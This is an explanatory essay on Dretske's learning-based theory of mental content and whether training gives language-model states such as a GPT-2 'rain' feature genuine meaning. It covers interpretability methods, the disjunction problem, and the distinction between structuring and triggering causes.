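# Learning-based theories of mental content and trained neural networks

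## What it would take for a network's internal states to mean something

Theories of mental content are attempts to explain how a thinker's internal states can be about something, such as how the firing of some neurons can be about dogs or Paris. On learning-based theories, what a state is about depends on the thinker's past. The philosopher Fred Dretske developed the best-known of these theories in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). On his account, an internal state comes to mean something when learning gives it control over behavior because of what it indicates. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, also get their internal states through repeated correction, which engineers call training. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether training gives those states meaning in the way that, on Dretske's account, learning gives meaning to states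 of an animal's brain.

### One state in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues the internal states of such models, has an entry for a state about three-quarters of the way through the network. Another language model labelled it "mentions of rain or related weather conditions". When the state is active, it makes some tokens more likely, above all "bows", "forest" and "drops", and to a lesser extent "storms" and "coat".

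None of these tokens starts with a space, so each continues a word that has already begun, and "rain" is the obvious beginning for all of them. The state may have more to do with the letters r-a-i-n than with the weather. A different state in the same layer seems more related to weather. According to Neuronpedia, it promotes "humidity", "moisture", "precipitation" and "rain", and it is active on about 0.3 percent of tokens, roughly nine times as often as the other state.

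Suppose GPT-2 processes a report of a wet afternoon, one of its internal states becomes active, and it predicts "raincoat" as the next word. Does the state mean rain? If so, did GPT-2 predict "raincoat" because the state means rain?

### Content, error and the naturalistic demand

The content of a state is what the state is about, or what it presents as being the case. A state with content can be wrong. It misrepresents when its content does not fit how things are. This separates content from what philosophers call natural meaning, the weaker relation in which smoke means fire and certain spots mean measles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, natural meaning leaves no room for falsehood, because if a child's spots mean measles, the child has measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well, and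 thoughts likewise keep their content when they are false.

It is hard to say what makes a case of misrepresentation an error. Suppose a state in an image network is active for horses and occasionally for a cow at night. The state might mean *horse*, in which case the cow produces a mistake, or it might mean *horse or cow at night*, in which case it is never mistaken. The record of when the state is active fits both descriptions equally well. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this difficulty, now called the disjunction problem, in 1984. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum dialogue addressed to people who study the insides of networks, concludes that a researcher who looks only at correlations cannot distinguish a state that is sometimes wrong from a state with several meanings.

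The rain states raise the same problem. Someone types "It rained in Cairo all day" about a day when Cairo was dry. The active state misrepresents if its content is that it rained, but it is correct if its content is only that the text mentions rain. Philosophers call content about the rain distal and content about the text proximal, because the text is nearer to the system in the causal chain.

Causal and learning-based theories must explain what gives a state its content without using any notion that already involves meaning, a requirement usually called naturalistic. This rules out saying that the state means rain because of its label, or because readers take the output to be about rain, since the meaning of labels and the understanding of readers are themselves content. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) write that a machine would need intrinsic meaning,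 which is meaning that does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

It is easy to violate this demand by accident. A commenter on the forum dialogue proposed that a "horse" state is mistaken when it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. The proposal is attractive, but a prediction itself has content, so a separate account is needed of what makes the prediction about a horse.

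### Information, content and explanation

People often confuse three questions about a state like this one: whether it carries information about rain, whether its content is rain, and whether having that content explains what the network does.

A state can easily carry information about a condition. In the usual statistical sense, it does so whenever the two are not independent, so that knowing one changes the probability of the other. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, point out that in this sense a person's heart rate represents their excitement and any non-constant function of some data represents the data. They also give an example of what information leaves out. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image will at first reach to the left for things on the right. A natural explanation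 is that their visual system misrepresents where things are, but the statistical definition doesn't capture this error, because their visual states carry exactly as much information about where things are as anyone else's.

Dretske used a stricter notion of information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, for him, a state cannot carry the information that it is raining unless it is raining. This widens the gap between information and content, since a state that falsely represents rain would not carry that information.

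Baker and colleagues list further conditions that different fields impose before calling something a representation: the information must bear on the system's goals, be in a format that later stages could use, and actually be used by them. The retina's output, for example, contains enough information to identify the objects in view, but extracting it takes a good deal more processing. Much of machine learning uses only the weakest notion, which requires just that a state carry information. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that usage as engineering shorthand but object when researchers move from it to claims about what a model represents in the philosopher's sense.

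Even if the state has a content, that content might make no difference to what the state does. Typing the password "swordfish" opens an account because of the order of the characters, not because the word names a fish. Similarly, the numerical value of a network's state affects later numbers, and those effects would apparently be the same whatever the state meant. A theory that gives the rain state a content has therefore not yet shown that the model outputs "raincoat" *because* of that content. Dretske cared most about this problem, which is why his theory is about behavior as much as meaning.

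### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million of them. The weights set how strongly each part of the network affects the next, and they stay fixed while someone uses the model. Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation for a particular input, so they change with each new text. At each token and each layer, GPT-2 Small has a list of 768 activations, which one can picture as a point in a space of 768 dimensions.

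Single activations seldom correspond to anything a person could name. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity that vary with some property of the input. A feature is often a direction in the activation space: the further the point lies along it, the more strongly the feature is active. The rain states above are features in this sense, and the tool that found them is a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form. From the list of activations $\mathbf{x}$, the autoencoder computes a strength $z_j$ for each feature $j$, and from all the strengths together it computes a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the list:

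$$z_j = \max(0,\; \mathbf{r}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_j), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

The autoencoder learns $\mathbf{r}_j$, $a_j$, $\mathbf{d}_j$ and $\mathbf{c}$, and the maximum replaces negative strengths with zero. The autoencoder's training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ towards $\mathbf{x}$ while keeping most of the strengths at zero. *LangFIR* (2026) defines the feature's direction as the list $\mathbf{d}_j$. For this GPT-2 layer, the autoencoder uses 24,576 features to describe 768 numbers. The autoencoder is not part of GPT-2 and was trained afterwards by a researcher, so showing that GPT-2 itself uses these features requires a further argument.

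To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a property, such as being about rain. The researcher then labels sentences by whether they have the property, records the activations each sentence produces, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about the property, but the network may not use that information. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that a powerful probe can learn the property on its own from surface cues. Hewitt and Liang addressed this by also giving the same probe a control task and counting only how much better it did on the real one. Probe results are harder to trust in larger models. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that chance correlations between activations and target properties become more numerous as models grow.

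Interventions test for use. The researcher sets a feature to a chosen value $\nu$, whatever the input, and puts the altered activations back into the network:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (\nu - z_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

Changing feature $j$ from its actual strength to a chosen one moves the reconstruction along that feature's direction by the difference between the two strengths, while every other feature keeps its strength. If the output changes too, the feature has a causal role. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the best-known example, in which Li and colleagues trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a record of the board in the model's activations, and when they altered that record, the model's predicted moves changed.

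Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, builds these methods into a test with three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding imagines the language model BERT wrongly rejecting the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggesting that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can misrepresent a word's part of speech. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps versions of the information and use criteria but drops misrepresentation, on the ground that a diagnostic test for representations does not need it. That may be fair if the aim is only to identify which states are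 representations, but it does not help with the Cairo sentence, where the dispute is over *what* the state represents. Forcing the feature on would make rain words more likely on either reading, so an intervention cannot settle the dispute.

### What training does, and where its signal comes from

Training starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them in small steps. Each step needs a number $L$, the loss, that measures how badly the network did on some examples. The general rule, gradient descent, is

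$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_k).$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for all the weights after $k$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. Each step lowers a weight if raising it would increase the error, raises it if that would reduce the error, and makes the largest changes to the weights that affect the error most. The kinds of training differ in where the error comes from.

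In self-supervised pretraining, the training signal comes from the data. The network receives part of a text and assigns probabilities to the next token. The loss is $-\log p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_i)$, which is small when the token that came next had a high probability. If the text is "she took an umbrella because of the rain" and the network gave "rain" a probability of 0.20, the loss at that point is 1.61; at 0.25 it would be 1.39. The loss depends on the probability given to the word in the text, not on whether it rained.

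In supervised learning, people supply a target for each input, such as the word "cat" for a photograph or the label "grammatical" or "ungrammatical" for a sentence. The loss has the same form as in next-token prediction, with the target in place of the next token. Chatbot developers use supervised learning after pretraining, on instructions paired with example answers. The target may depend on something outside the data, since whoever wrote "cat" presumably looked and saw a cat.

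In reinforcement learning, the network produces an output $y$ for an input $x$ and receives a score $R$, the reward, rather than a right answer. In the simplest version, the weights change by $\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which makes $y$ more likely in proportion to its reward, or less likely if the reward is negative. The reward can come from the rules of a game, but for chatbots it often comes from a second network, called a reward model. In the form of preference training that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, without straying too far from its earlier behavior.

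None of these formulas has a term for what a state means. Training changes a weight because of the weight's effect on a number, even when the people who wrote the labels had meanings in mind.

### Why history is a candidate

The rain state's present correlations leave its content open, but its history may show which of the correlated conditions explains why training kept the state and connected it to those outputs. Biologists and philosophers use history in this way to say what organs are for. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts, so pumping is its function and a heart that does not pump is failing. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same reasoning to internal states. If selection or learning kept a state because it carried information about some condition, carrying that information becomes the state's function, and the state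 misrepresents when it is active without the condition. Learning is a more plausible source of most contents than evolution, since natural selection can hardly have produced separate states for skyscrapers or movie stars.

A drawback of a strictly historical theory is that two otherwise identical systems can differ in content because of their origins. Landau and Keren cite Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that lightning produces by accident. On such a theory, Swampman's states have no content at first. The same would be true of a file of random numbers that happened to match GPT-2's weights.

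The rival theories avoid this result because they base content on the system as it is now. Fodor's theory appeals to present causal relations. On his account, a state means *horse* if cows at night trigger it only because horses do, and not the other way round. On the inferential-role view, which Piantadosi and Hill have applied to language models, a state gets its content from its connections with other states. Theories of structural resemblance hold that internal states represent what they share a structure with, as a map does. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines the prospects of these theories for language models. For Daniel Dennett, a system has a belief if an interpreter can predict its behavior well by treating it as a rational agent with that belief.

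## Dretske's account of how learning gives an indicator its meaning

Unlike these rivals, Dretske looked for the source of content in the past, mostly in what the individual thinker has learned. His account in *Explaining Behavior* starts from a relation that existed before there were any thinkers.

### Indication

If the fifth ring of a tree stump is much wider than the rest, the tree grew unusually well in its fifth year. This is so whether or not anyone looks at the stump. Dretske called the relation indication. Roughly, one state of affairs indicates another if it would not have occurred without the other. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, puts the condition in terms of probability. A sign $S$ indicates a condition $F$ when, given certain fixed background conditions,

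$$P(F \mid S) = 1.$$

The background conditions can be quite local. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, discusses Dretske's example of a doorbell. Its ringing indicates that someone is at the door if, in that neighborhood, it would not ring unless someone were there. Where animals regularly press the buttons, the ringing does not indicate this. Likewise, the signs an animal uses to find food may be reliable only in its natural habitat.

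Still, a signal must actually depend on what it carries information about. Suppose one person's phone rings whenever a stranger dials somebody else, but only by coincidence. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, denied that the ringing carries information about the stranger's call, because no regularity connects the two events.

Like natural meaning, indication cannot be false, since $F$ is certain whenever $S$ occurs. When a raccoon presses the doorbell, the ringing does not indicate a visitor at all, so it does not indicate one falsely. The same signal can also indicate several connected conditions. In a dry region, the wide ring indicates both strong growth and heavy rain in the fifth year. Indication is therefore not enough for content, which is about one thing rather than everything connected with it.

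Requiring a probability of one is strict, but Dretske had defended it for the theory of information that he published in 1981 and later built on. Suppose a signal carried the information that a condition holds whenever it made that condition at least 90 percent likely. A signal that made each of two independent conditions 91 percent likely would then carry the information that each holds but not that both do, because the probability of both is only about 83 percent.

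Information would also be lost in copying. If each copy makes its original 91 percent likely, a copy of a copy may make the first message only 83 percent likely, even though each step met the standard. Dretske wanted faithful copying to preserve information, and called this the xerox principle. He also could not see where to set a lower threshold without being arbitrary. Finally, he thought that information should be good enough for knowledge. If all you know about a ball is that it came from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you do not know that it is red.

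In Dretske's 1981 account, the probability also depended on what the receiver of the signal already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the later version relies on background conditions instead, because knowledge already has content.

### How reward recruits an indicator

A thermostat contains a strip made of two metals, and its curvature indicates the temperature. An engineer connected the strip to the heating because of this, which gave the strip what Dretske called a function to indicate the temperature. Something with a function can fail to perform it, as the strip would if it rusted stiff. Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function to indicate.

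The thermostat gets its function from an engineer, who already has beliefs and goals. Dretske needed a process that gives things such functions without anyone intending it. He found one in operant conditioning, the kind of learning in which reward makes an action more frequent.

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the process with a rat in a cage that has a light and a lever. Let $F$ be the light being on, $M$ the movement of pressing the lever, and $C$ some state in the rat's brain that indicates $F$. Before training, the rat already has $C$, but $C$ does not make it press the lever. The rat gets food only if it presses the lever while the light is on, which it eventually does by chance. Over many trials, $C$ gradually comes to cause $M$.

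Dretske calls this last step recruitment. The rat has other internal states, including some that indicate noises or smells in the laboratory. $C$ gained control of the lever-pressing because it was active when pressing produced food, and it was active then because it indicated the light. If food had come regardless of the light, $C$ would not have acquired this role. So the fact that $C$ indicates $F$ partly explains why $C$ now causes $M$.

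$C$ thereby acquires the function of indicating $F$. Lockery and Stich quote Dretske's claim that $C$ gets "its semantics, a genuine meaning, at the very moment" when its indicating $F$ becomes relevant to explaining the behavior. Dretske counted such a state as a belief, or at least a primitive version of one, following Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong, who compared beliefs to maps by which we steer. On this view, an indicator that has no control over behavior is not yet a belief.

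Lockery and Stich think that $C$ and $M$ correspond to something in the brain. Physiologists have long known of neural states that vary with particular stimuli, and they can produce twitches, blinks and scratches by stimulating the right places in the brain and spinal cord. Richardson (1996) describes an example from owls in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*. Some neurons in an owl's midbrain fire only for sounds from one region of space, and they send signals to an area that helps to turn the owl's head.

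The evidence for the learning step was weaker, because in 1989 physiologists could say very little about how operant conditioning works in the brain. Lockery and Stich therefore relied on classical conditioning, in which the reward follows a stimulus whatever the animal does, as when Pavlov's dogs got meat powder after a bell. They concluded that Dretske's sketch fits the biology quite well and gives animal psychology a useful notion of representation, but is a poor model of human thought.

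### The monarch and the viceroy

Dretske's example of error involves a bird and two kinds of butterfly. Monarchs store a noxious substance from the plants they eat. Viceroys look like monarchs but, in the example, taste fine.

For example, a young bird might live in a region with many monarch butterflies and no viceroys, which look like monarchs. It eats a few monarchs, finds them disgusting, and then avoids them. The bird has an internal state $C$ that becomes active when it sees a monarch. Because the region has no look-alikes, $C$ indicates monarchs. The bad taste plays the same role as the food in the rat example, except that it discourages eating. $C$ comes to cause avoidance because of what it indicates, and so acquires the function of indicating monarchs.

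Later, the bird meets its first viceroy, which is good to eat. $C$ becomes active, and the bird leaves the viceroy alone. No monarch is present, so $C$ does not indicate one on this occasion. But $C$ still has the function of indicating monarchs, which it acquired during learning, and it is failing at that function. In Dretske's sense, it misrepresents the viceroy as a monarch, and this is why the bird does not eat it.

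The biology of monarchs and viceroys is more complicated than Dretske's example. *Readers wildlife photos and a biology lesson* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014) explains that monarchs get their poison from milkweed and are quite edible if they have fed on something else. It describes years of teaching the pair as the textbook case of a harmless species mimicking a harmful one, but says only that the viceroy "was supposed to be" tasty. Dretske's argument doesn't depend on these particular species, since it requires only that an edible insect can resemble a nasty one.

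On this account, a state can misrepresent only if it was once accurate. $C$ had to indicate monarchs during learning, because otherwise there would have been nothing to recruit it for. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers this a serious defect in theories like Dretske's. For example, it may be that nothing in the world has the colors that people see, in which case color experience misrepresents everyone's surroundings in the same way every time. But on Dretske's theory, an experience that was never right about color could not have acquired the function of indicating it. The theory explains occasional errors well, but it seems to rule out an error that was present from the start.

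### Instinct, and Dennett's reply

Some moths dive when they hear a bat. A state in the moth indicates the bat and causes the dive, and it does so because ancestors with this connection escaped being eaten. Dretske denied that the moth dives for a reason, although its case looks much like that of the trained bird.

Dretske distinguishes why one moth dives from why the population consists of moths that dive. A moth's genes give it the connection from the sound to the dive. It would have the same connection even if every bat had died out before it hatched, and its state would then indicate no bats. So what the moth's state indicates does not help explain why that state makes it dive. Natural selection explains why the population consists of such moths, just as a club's rule of admitting only left-handed people explains why all its members are left-handed, but not why any one of them is. The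 bird is different because the taste of monarchs changed its own connections.

The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that in 1986 Dretske required learning for any determinate content. By 1988 he seems to have dropped that general requirement, while maintaining that only learning yields content that explains behavior. An evolved state might thus represent a bat without that content explaining why the animal dives.

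Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, replied that evolution can play the same role as learning. On this view, we need to explain why a state's effects suit what the state is about. Selection produces that fit over many generations, much as reward does within one life. Laurier, in *Fonction d'indication et sélection naturelle*, also argues that evolved and learned functions have the same explanatory value.

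The case of the extinct bats is less decisive than it looks, because a trained rat can be in the same position. If an experimenter rewires the cage so that the light no longer has anything to do with food, the rat will keep pressing for a while, even though the light no longer indicates that pressing will work. In both animals, past circumstances created the connection between signal and response, and it can outlast them. Dretske is right that a difference remains, since reward changed this individual rat, whereas selection never rewired any individual moth. But people who ask why a moth dives usually want to know what the diving is for, and evolution explains that just as well as learning does.

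### Monarch, or monarch or viceroy?

Dretske's verdict on the bird depends on $C$ meaning *monarch*. If $C$ meant *monarch or viceroy*, the bird would make no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, and indication alone does not solve it. If something is certain to be a monarch, it is also certain to be a monarch or a viceroy, so a state that indicates the first condition also indicates the second.

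Recruitment does better. The bird learned to avoid orange-and-black butterflies because monarchs taste bad. There were no viceroys, so they contributed nothing. If the content of $C$ is the condition that explains the learning, *monarch* has the stronger claim. (A viceroy would have activated $C$ even then, had one strayed in, and this causes trouble over when the learning period ends.)

If the bird instead lives where 95 of every 100 such butterflies are monarchs and 5 are viceroys, and it can't tell them apart by sight, it will probably still learn to avoid them, since most of them taste foul. But $P(\text{monarch} \mid C)$ is now 0.95, so $C$ does not indicate monarchs. It indicates only that a monarch or a viceroy is present, so that has to be its content. This result is strange because the viceroys tasted fine and, if anything, slowed the learning down, yet they have become part of what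 the bird learned to represent.

Stich asks what happens between these two places. Suppose a species of bird lives across a state. At one end both butterflies are common, at the other there are only monarchs, and in between viceroys become steadily rarer. Stich sees no principled way to say where $C$ stops indicating *monarch or viceroy* and starts indicating *monarch*. If a bird in the middle avoids one of the very few viceroys there, the theory doesn't determine whether the bird has made a mistake.

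A strict reader of Dretske could reply that even one viceroy in the region destroys the indication. A single stray butterfly would then change what every bird there could learn to represent, and the reader would still have to say how large the region is. Someone who draws the boundary to exclude viceroys has thereby decided the bird's content. This is a weakness in the theory, because the background conditions were supposed to be in place before the bird's state had any content.

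### The butterfly or the light from its wings

A bird sees a monarch by means of light from the butterfly's wings and a pattern on the bird's retina. In a region without look-alikes, $C$ indicates the light and the pattern as reliably as it indicates the butterfly, and both helped the bird to learn. If $C$ represents the proximal pattern, then the bird again makes no mistake when it sees a viceroy, because the pattern is there.

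Dretske discussed this problem in a 1986 paper, using bacteria as an example. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that pull them towards magnetic north. In northern waters this takes them down to the sediment, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up into that water, where they die. The magnetosome could be described as misrepresenting where the safe water is, but it could equally be described as correctly doing its job of detecting the local direction of magnetic north.

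Richardson sets out how Dretske tried to settle whether the bacterium's internal state represents magnetic north or safe water. If the bacterium also had a light sensor, it could find the deep, safe water by moving away from brightness. Either cue would then be enough without the other, so neither would seem to be what the internal state is for, but both would indicate the safe water. A critic can answer that the state represents *magnetic north or dim light*, which is still proximal.

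Dretske then brought in learning. An animal that learns by association keeps acquiring new cues, so the list of things that set off a given state keeps growing. But we don't think a person's idea of a cow comes to be about something else whenever the person learns another way to recognize cows. If content stays the same while the list grows, the list cannot be the content. For a bird that learned to recognize monarchs by their flight as well as their color, the obvious candidate for the content would be the butterfly itself.

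The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the argument seems to leave no room for representation by innate sensory systems, which do not depend on learned cues. Philosophers also still dispute whether the argument succeeds. Even a growing list of cues might have one stable description, such as *some cue that experience has linked with a foul taste*, and that condition involves only the animal's senses and memory. Dretske has shown that no fixed list of cues is the content, but he has not ruled out every proximal content.

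Pushing the content outwards also doesn't settle how far out it should go. Stich describes a rat's cage in which the experimenter closes one switch to turn on the light and another to connect the bar to the food dispenser. After training, the rat's state $C$ indicates that the light is on, but also that the experimenter is in the lab, that both switches are closed, that the city's power grid is working, and that pressing the bar will now produce food. Stich is willing to rule out the power grid, but he can't see why $C$ should represent the light rather than the availability of food. If anything, the availability of food explains the learning better, since the light mattered to the rat only because food was available when it was on.

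Richardson thinks this puzzle has a solution but that Dretske's own reply to Stich was inadequate. He thinks the theory lacks a proper analysis of functions.

### Certainty, functions and the conditioning data

Several of these difficulties come from requiring a probability of one. Dretske knew the objection that few conditional probabilities in nature are really one, so hardly any information would reach anyone. The background conditions are meant to help with this. If no look-alikes are around and the light is good, the sight of a monarch may well make it certain that a monarch is present. But the account must then specify these conditions without using the content they are supposed to explain.

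The requirement also fits badly with the learning that Dretske relies on, because animals learn from cues that are only usually right. The bird in the mixed region can learn to avoid orange-and-black butterflies, and even a bird that meets only monarchs may occasionally catch one that fed on harmless plants. Conditioning depends on whether a cue makes the outcome more likely, and a probability of one has no special effect. Dretske insisted on certainty mostly for reasons to do with knowledge and the transmission of messages. Those reasons may be good ones there, but they do not show that an indicator has to be perfect before reward can recruit it.

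Ruth Millikan's theory drops the requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she allows a state to represent a condition that its occurrence never guaranteed, as long as the two went together often enough for the systems that use the state to benefit. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and on this theory the state that guides its tongue represents frog food, because getting food is what made the snapping useful. For the bird in the mixed region, the same reasoning would give $C$ a content like *foul-tasting butterfly*, so avoiding a viceroy would again be a mistake.

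Godfrey-Smith (1992) is more critical of Dretske in *Indication and adaptation*. He argues that the attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, although he thinks parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle objected to the notion of function on which Dretske's theory depends. Dretske never defines it, and she argued that the notion he implicitly uses does not fit the experimental data on operant conditioning. She thought the theory could be repaired by basing functions on the changes that learning is known to make in the brain. To explain a piece of behavior, one then needs to know which conditions in the world correlate with a neural circuit's activity, and which movement follows. Where the activity correlates with several conditions, the animal's goals can help to pick out the relevant one.

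This would help with Stich's rat, whose goal is presumably food rather than light. It might also help with the bird, since a goal of avoiding nasty meals would pick out the nasty butterflies. But a goal is itself about something, so the repair also requires an account of what makes food the rat's goal.

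## Triggering causes, structuring causes and what training explains

Even if Dretske could settle which condition a state represents, he would still have to show that this content explains what the animal does. Lockery and Stich illustrate Dretske's worry with a man who walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks he can get one there. Electrical impulses from the man's nervous system make his muscles contract, and biologists may one day be able to account for all of these impulses. His thought about the drink would then seem to have nothing left to explain.

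### Two kinds of cause

Ludwig explains Dretske's answer with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. On a cold evening, the triggering cause is the drop in temperature, which sets off the process. The structuring cause is what the person who wired the house did, perhaps years ago. It explains why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine, which the drop in temperature does not explain.

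Someone can know everything about the trigger and still not know the structuring cause. Lockery and Stich imagine visiting a friend whose garage door opens as the day gets warmer. The visitors could trace how the metal strip bends, closes the circuit and sends current to the motor, and still wonder why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Maybe the open door cools the house or lets the dog out in warm weather, or maybe somebody did it as a joke, but the circuit would work the same way in each case.

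The wiring is the result of the structuring cause. Inspecting the wires shows that the strip controls the door, but not why anyone connected the two.

### Behavior as a process

If Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, her arm moves, but she hasn't moved it. Dretske identifies behavior with the process in which an internal state $C$ causes a movement $M$, rather than with $M$ itself. Explaining why Bonnie raised her arm therefore means explaining why something inside her made it rise, which is different from explaining the event of its rising.

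Dretske thought that reasons answer the question about the process by giving a structuring cause. When the trained rat presses the lever, the light triggers $C$, which moves the rat's paw through its nerves and muscles. The rat's training explains why $C$ leads to pressing the lever rather than to scratching. Since the training worked as it did partly because $C$ indicated the light, Dretske concluded that the meaning of $C$ helps to explain the rat's behavior. Biology explains the movement of the paw, and the two explanations don't compete because they explain different things.

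### The same distinction in a network

In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), Dretske applied the distinction to a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. For this example to match the thermostat example, "programming" has to mean the act of writing the program, rather than the program itself.

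When GPT-2 Small has just read "rain" and continues with "coat", the text and the activations it produces are the triggering cause. If the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the random draw is part of the trigger too. The weights correspond to the wiring, and the training that set them is the structuring cause. Different questions about this one output therefore have different answers:

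| Question | Answer | What the answer cites |
|---|---|---|
| Why did "coat" come now and not three words earlier? | The text had only just reached "rain". | Triggering cause |
| How did the activations make "coat" likely? | The weights turned them into a high probability for "coat". | Present structure |
| Why do these activations favor "coat" rather than "spoon"? | In the training texts, "coat" often followed "rain", and "spoon" did not. | Structuring cause |
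| Why does a similar network, trained only on French, not do this? | Its developers gave it different texts. | Structuring cause |

A simplified network shows how the history gets into the weights. Suppose that a single weight $w$ connects a rain feature to the token "coat". At training step $k$, let $z_k$ be the strength of the feature and $p_k$ the probability that the network gives to "coat". Let $y_k$ be 1 if "coat" comes next in the text and 0 if it does not. With one example per step, gradient descent changes the weight by $\eta\,(y_k - p_k)\,z_k$, so after $K$ steps

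$$w_K = w_0 + \eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (y_k - p_k)\,z_k.$$

For example, suppose $\eta$ is 0.1, the strength of the feature is 1 and the probability of "coat" is 0.2. If "coat" comes next, the weight rises by 0.08. If another token comes next, it falls by 0.02. If the feature is inactive, the weight doesn't change. These changes add up over training, so the final weight depends on how often "coat" did or did not follow the feature. Real training changes millions of weights at once, including those that produce the feature, but each weight accumulates changes in this way.

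### An argument from training to content

Someone who thinks that training gives networks contents and reasons in Dretske's way could argue as follows:

1. During training, an internal state $C$ of the network indicates a condition $F$.
2. Training gives $C$ influence over the network's outputs because $C$ indicates $F$.
3. $C$ thereby comes to represent $F$.
4. The fact that $C$ represents $F$ is the structuring cause of the later outputs that $C$ triggers.
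5. The reason belongs to the system that is now acting.

If all five premises are true, the network produces those outputs for a reason of its own, which is that it represents $F$.

Premise 1 is false if no state of the network depended reliably enough on $F$ during training. Premise 2 is false if $C$ gained its influence because of something else, such as the letters r-a-i-n rather than the weather. Training a second network on data in which the letters and the weather are not correlated could test this. Premise 3 is false if a state needs more than this kind of history to have content, or if the history gives it a content other than $F$. Premise 5 is false if the reason belongs to the developers who chose the data and the loss, as the reason for a thermostat's wiring belongs to the person who installed it.

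Premise 4 is false if something other than the content of $C$ explains why $C$ leads to those outputs. The network's states could then have contents that explain none of what the network does.

### Whether the weights make the history irrelevant

Anyone who has GPT-2's weights can compute the probability of "coat" after a given text without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. If $x$ is the text, $\theta$ the weights and $h$ the training history, then

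$$P(\text{coat} \mid x, \theta, h) = P(\text{coat} \mid x, \theta).$$

Philosophers say that the weights screen off the training history. Many conclude from cases like this that history, and any content that depends on it, has no effect on behavior.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives a test for this kind of irrelevance. A property of a cause is relevant to an effect only if the effect would not have occurred without that property. A soda machine dispenses a soda for a convincing counterfeit dollar because it responds to the bill's size, design and texture, so where the bill was printed makes no difference. On Dretske's theory, content is like the bill's origin because it depends on the past. The file of random numbers that happens to match GPT-2's weights is like the counterfeit, because it would continue "rain" with "coat" even though it has no training behind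 it.

Dretske accepted much of this. In *It Is What You Think*, Lalor (1997) quotes Dretske's concession that an event without the meaning, but otherwise the same, would have exactly the same effects. Dretske claimed only that meaning helps to explain why events of one type cause events of another type in a given animal. In *Mental Causation* (1999), he agreed that meaning is extrinsic (it depends on more than the state itself) and that causation is intrinsic, but he denied that the reasons that explain behavior also cause it.

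Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, illustrates the position with a person who has an internal state that represents cows. When the state is active, its physical properties make the person cross the barn to get a milking stool. The fact that the state represents cows does not trigger this movement, but the state's past successes with cows explain why it leads the person to fetch a milking stool rather than a saddle.

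I think the objection from screening off proves less than it seems to.

In the thermostat, the closed circuit screens off the temperature in the same way, since once the circuit is closed, the heater comes on whatever the room's temperature. The cold is still a cause of the heater coming on. Later links in a causal chain often screen off earlier ones, but the earlier ones are still causes. Training can therefore explain why GPT-2 continues "rain" with "coat", even though the weights are enough to compute that continuation. But premise 4 also requires that the explanation be a fact about meaning.

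Lalor discusses another defense, by Colin Allen. A counterfeit bill buys things only because most bills are genuine, so genuineness matters even to the counterfeit's success. Likewise, a state without content might have its usual effects only because most states of its type have content. This defense doesn't help with the file of random numbers, which would give the same continuations even if nobody had ever trained a network.

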